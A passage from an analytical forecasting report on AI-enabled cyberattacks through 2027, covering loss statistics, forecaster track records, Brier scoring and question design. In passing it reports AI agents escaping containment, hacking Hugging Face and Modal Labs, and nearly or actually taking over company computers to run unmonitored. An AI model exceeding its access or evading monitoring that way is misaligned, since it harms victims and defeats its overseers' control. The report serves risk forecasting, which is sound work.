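Reported losses grew faster than this from 2022 to 2025, rising from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, or about 27 percent a year. Another six years at that rate would bring them to about $86 billion. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario, so continuing the old trend would put losses near the top of their range. Their forecast growth rate is lower partly because they expected losses to jump by almost half in 2026 alone. Measured from 2025, growth in the rapid scenario is 22 percent a year, still below the old rate.

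The experts expect losses to grow by 18 percent a year, but most of those losses have little to do with intrusions, so this is not a forecast of growth in AI-enabled intrusions. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that fraud made up 85 percent of the 2025 losses. The FBI's *IC3 Brochure* puts investment fraud at $8.6 billion and data breaches at $435 million, or 2 percent of the total. Adding personal data breaches, a separate category, brings the share to 8 percent. The panel was also thinking mainly of fraud, since many respondents named AI-enabled deception as a main cause of future losses.

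The number of complaints is closer than total losses to what a forecaster of intrusions needs. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 3,963 complaints about data breaches, 3,611 about ransomware and 893 about malicious software, together less than 1 percent of that year's million or more complaints. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) gives 3,727 data breach complaints for 2023 and 3,204 for 2024. Breach complaints rose by only 6 percent from 2023 to 2025, while total losses rose sharply. But from 2024 to 2025, breach complaints rose by 24 percent and total losses by 26 percent, so anyone who looked only at that year would have thought that losses tracked intrusions well.

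The FBI also tagged 22,364 complaints as related to AI. ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Scams* (2026) reports that these involved losses of more than $893 million, and that the FBI warned about chat generators and deepfakes. Most of these cases are therefore probably frauds that the minimum definition leaves out. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents, and calls for indicators beyond total cost.

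The panel's experts also gave a 62 percent chance, and its superforecasters a 70 percent chance, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Cyberattacks were among the causes they named most often. This forecast covers rare disasters, and the number of ordinary intrusions could grow tenfold without such a disaster.

### Does the habit of underestimating AI carry over?

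Forecasts of hacking ability have mostly been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions 421 people made for the end of 2025. When they answered, the best score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, was 35 percent. Their median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent, the largest miss among the survey's five benchmarks. Some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

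Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, did better. His paper is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. He predicted 80 percent on Cybench for the end of 2025, although he meant a developer's best internal model with up to ten attempts per task. He also forecast a "hacking horizon", the length of task that takes a team of five top professionals a given time and that AI completes half the time:

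| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Growth over the year | | 5 times | 6 times | 40,000 times |

Five people working for 50 minutes is about four hours of expert work, close to the three hours that Lyptus Research measured for two models from February 2026. The growth rates for 2025 and 2026 also match AISI's 5.9-fold a year. The large jump in 2027 depends on the scenario's assumption that AI takes over most AI research and makes progress a thousand times faster by December. If anything like that happened, no forecast based on past incidents would hold.

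*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, and they were too low because the faster trend continued. Giving equal weight to AISI's old doubling time of 8 months and the newer one of 4.7 months would repeat this mistake.

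Even short-range forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that began on 20 April, the median expert expected the longest software time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd notes that a model had already reached three hours in April.

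Forecasts of what AI does in the world have a more mixed record. Dean gave a leading company's best model only about a 1 percent chance, as of December 2026, of taking control of enough of the company's computers to run its own work unmonitored. OpenAI's agents came close to this in the summer and may have achieved it. The ten security specialists Dean polled thought an AI would need a hacking horizon of about a year to take over its own server. But they were asked about a data centre built to withstand state-sponsored hackers, and Dean put leading American companies two security levels below that. Forecasts of incidents can be too low simply because forecasters assume the defences are stronger than they are.

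However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The 421 forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30 billion.

The error seems to affect forecasts of when an AI will first do something and how much people will use AI, but it seems to matter less for events that also need a motive, a weak victim and an official attribution. A count of reported attacks falls between these two groups. If incidents grow with capability raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, and capability grows twice as much as expected, there will be 1.4 to 2 times as many incidents as expected. The effect on 2027 should be smaller, because most attackers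 use models several months behind the best ones, and much of the ability they will have in early 2027 already exists. The record therefore supports a high end of 750 reports, but not raising the median of 400.

Some expert opinions can't be tested like this. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo said in July that models able to compromise an entire business network without a skilled human could spread within a year. That fits the 50 percent chance of such an open-weight model by the end of April 2027, but a claim that something "could" happen is compatible with any outcome. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that near-term advances will favour attackers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 88 percent of 42 cybersecurity experts expected AI to bring defenders significant or transformational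 gains. Both views could be right, and neither includes an estimate of how many attacks will happen.

### Score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. (Some websites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score.)

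Take the 80 percent chance of a hostile operation against AI developers in 2027. If one happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If none happens, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who exaggerated to 95 percent would score 0.0025 or 0.9025. If the true chance is 80 percent, the honest forecast averages

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16,

while the exaggerated one averages 0.18. Forecasters therefore get the best average score by giving the probability they really believe.

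One result is very weak evidence of skill. If an operation happens, the 95 percent forecast will look best, even if the forecaster was reckless. To show skill, a forecaster needs dozens of scored questions and a simple baseline to beat, such as the 67 percent that comes from assuming the 2026 rate continues. The score should also use a forecast from a fixed date. On the RAND question, the 4 percent forecast at the close scores 0.0016, which is better than the 0.04 for the 20 percent forecast in January, mostly because the later forecast was easier to make.

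AI forecasting systems now make it easy to get a second opinion on a forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the best ten.

### Two questions for 2027

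A question is resolvable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer. These two match the forecasts already made.

| | All organisations | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will *AI Hacking Incidents* list at least 240 attacks dated 2027 in which AI did attack work? | Will at least one hostile AI-enabled operation in 2027 gain, or try to gain, access to an AI developer's internal systems? |
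| Source | A copy of the list saved on 31 January 2028 | A public statement by the victim, a government, the company that runs the model or the main investigator |
| What counts | Entries marked semi-autonomous or on its own, with any grade of evidence | Companies on a list of about 50 fixed before 1 January 2027; confirmed or strong evidence of AI use |
| What doesn't | Entries in which AI only assisted | Accidents, authorised tests, stolen user accounts, and breaches that stop at a supplier |
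| Late reports | Count if Miessler adds them by 31 January 2028 | Count if published by 31 March 2028 |
| If the source fails | Void the question if the list closes or changes its inclusion rules | Three people named in advance decide disputed cases by majority |
| Forecast | 50% | 80% |

The first question works better with two more thresholds, at 100 and 500 attacks. The forecast's 80 percent range implies about a 90 percent chance of at least 100 attacks and a 10 percent chance of more than 500. Averaging the Brier scores for the three thresholds tests the whole range.

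Naming the source matters even when everyone agrees about what happened. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, and OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) is a third entry for the same attack. A question that counted entries in the OECD's monitor would count this attack at least three times. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) is a good model. It named one source and gave that source's past counts, including 965 victims in March 2025 and 528 in April, so forecasters could see how much the count varies from month to month.

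Small differences in wording can also decide how a forecasting question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in a survey when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because both models were already public.

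The later deadline for AI developers gives victims time to publish and investigators time to find out who was responsible, which can change the answer, as it did for Hugging Face. An attack that comes to light after the deadline doesn't change the answer, but it still counts toward the base rate for the next forecast.

### What should change the forecast

Epoch AI expects many more attacks if abilities like those used against Hugging Face become widely available, or if AIs attack on their own initiative. The table covers both conditions and changes in the counts.

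| What happens | Change to the 2027 forecast |
|---|---|
| The 2026 count on 31 January 2027 differs from 226 | Multiply the new count by 1.8. A count of 250 gives 450 reports |
| The list shows an unexpected number of attacks for January to March, as of 30 April | Move halfway to the yearly rate they imply. If there are 150, go from 400 to 500 |
| An open-weight model that can take over Zero Energy arrives by the end of April | Raise attack work from 240 to 270 |
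| No such model arrives by the end of June | Lower attack work from 240 to 190 |
| New AISI results show time horizons doubling about every three months | Raise both counts by about a quarter |
| AI developers publish far fewer cases while governments report more | Lower both published counts by 10 to 20 percent, but not the estimate of real attacks |
| Two hostile operations hit AI developers by the end of March | Raise the expected number for the year from 3.3 to about 6 |
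| No hostile operation against AI developers is public by the end of June | Lower the chance for the year from 80 to about 45 percent |
| Better isolation of hacking tests halves the rate of accidents | Lower the chance of an accident at an AI developer from 67 to 48 percent |

The changes for the January to March count, AISI's results and developers' publishing are judgements, while the others follow from the earlier calculations. For example, averaging over the three possible rates gives a 36 percent chance of no hostile operation in the first half of 2027 and a 20 percent chance of none all year. If the first half passes without one, the chance of one in the second half is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 44 percent. The forecast should be slightly higher because an attack from the spring may still come to light.

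Forecasters shouldn't add all these changes together. A strong open-weight model in March would probably raise the spring count as well, so a forecaster who has already moved from 400 to 500 because of the count should not raise the forecast again for the model. A forecaster who keeps a dated note of each change and its reason can score the updates as well as the original forecast.
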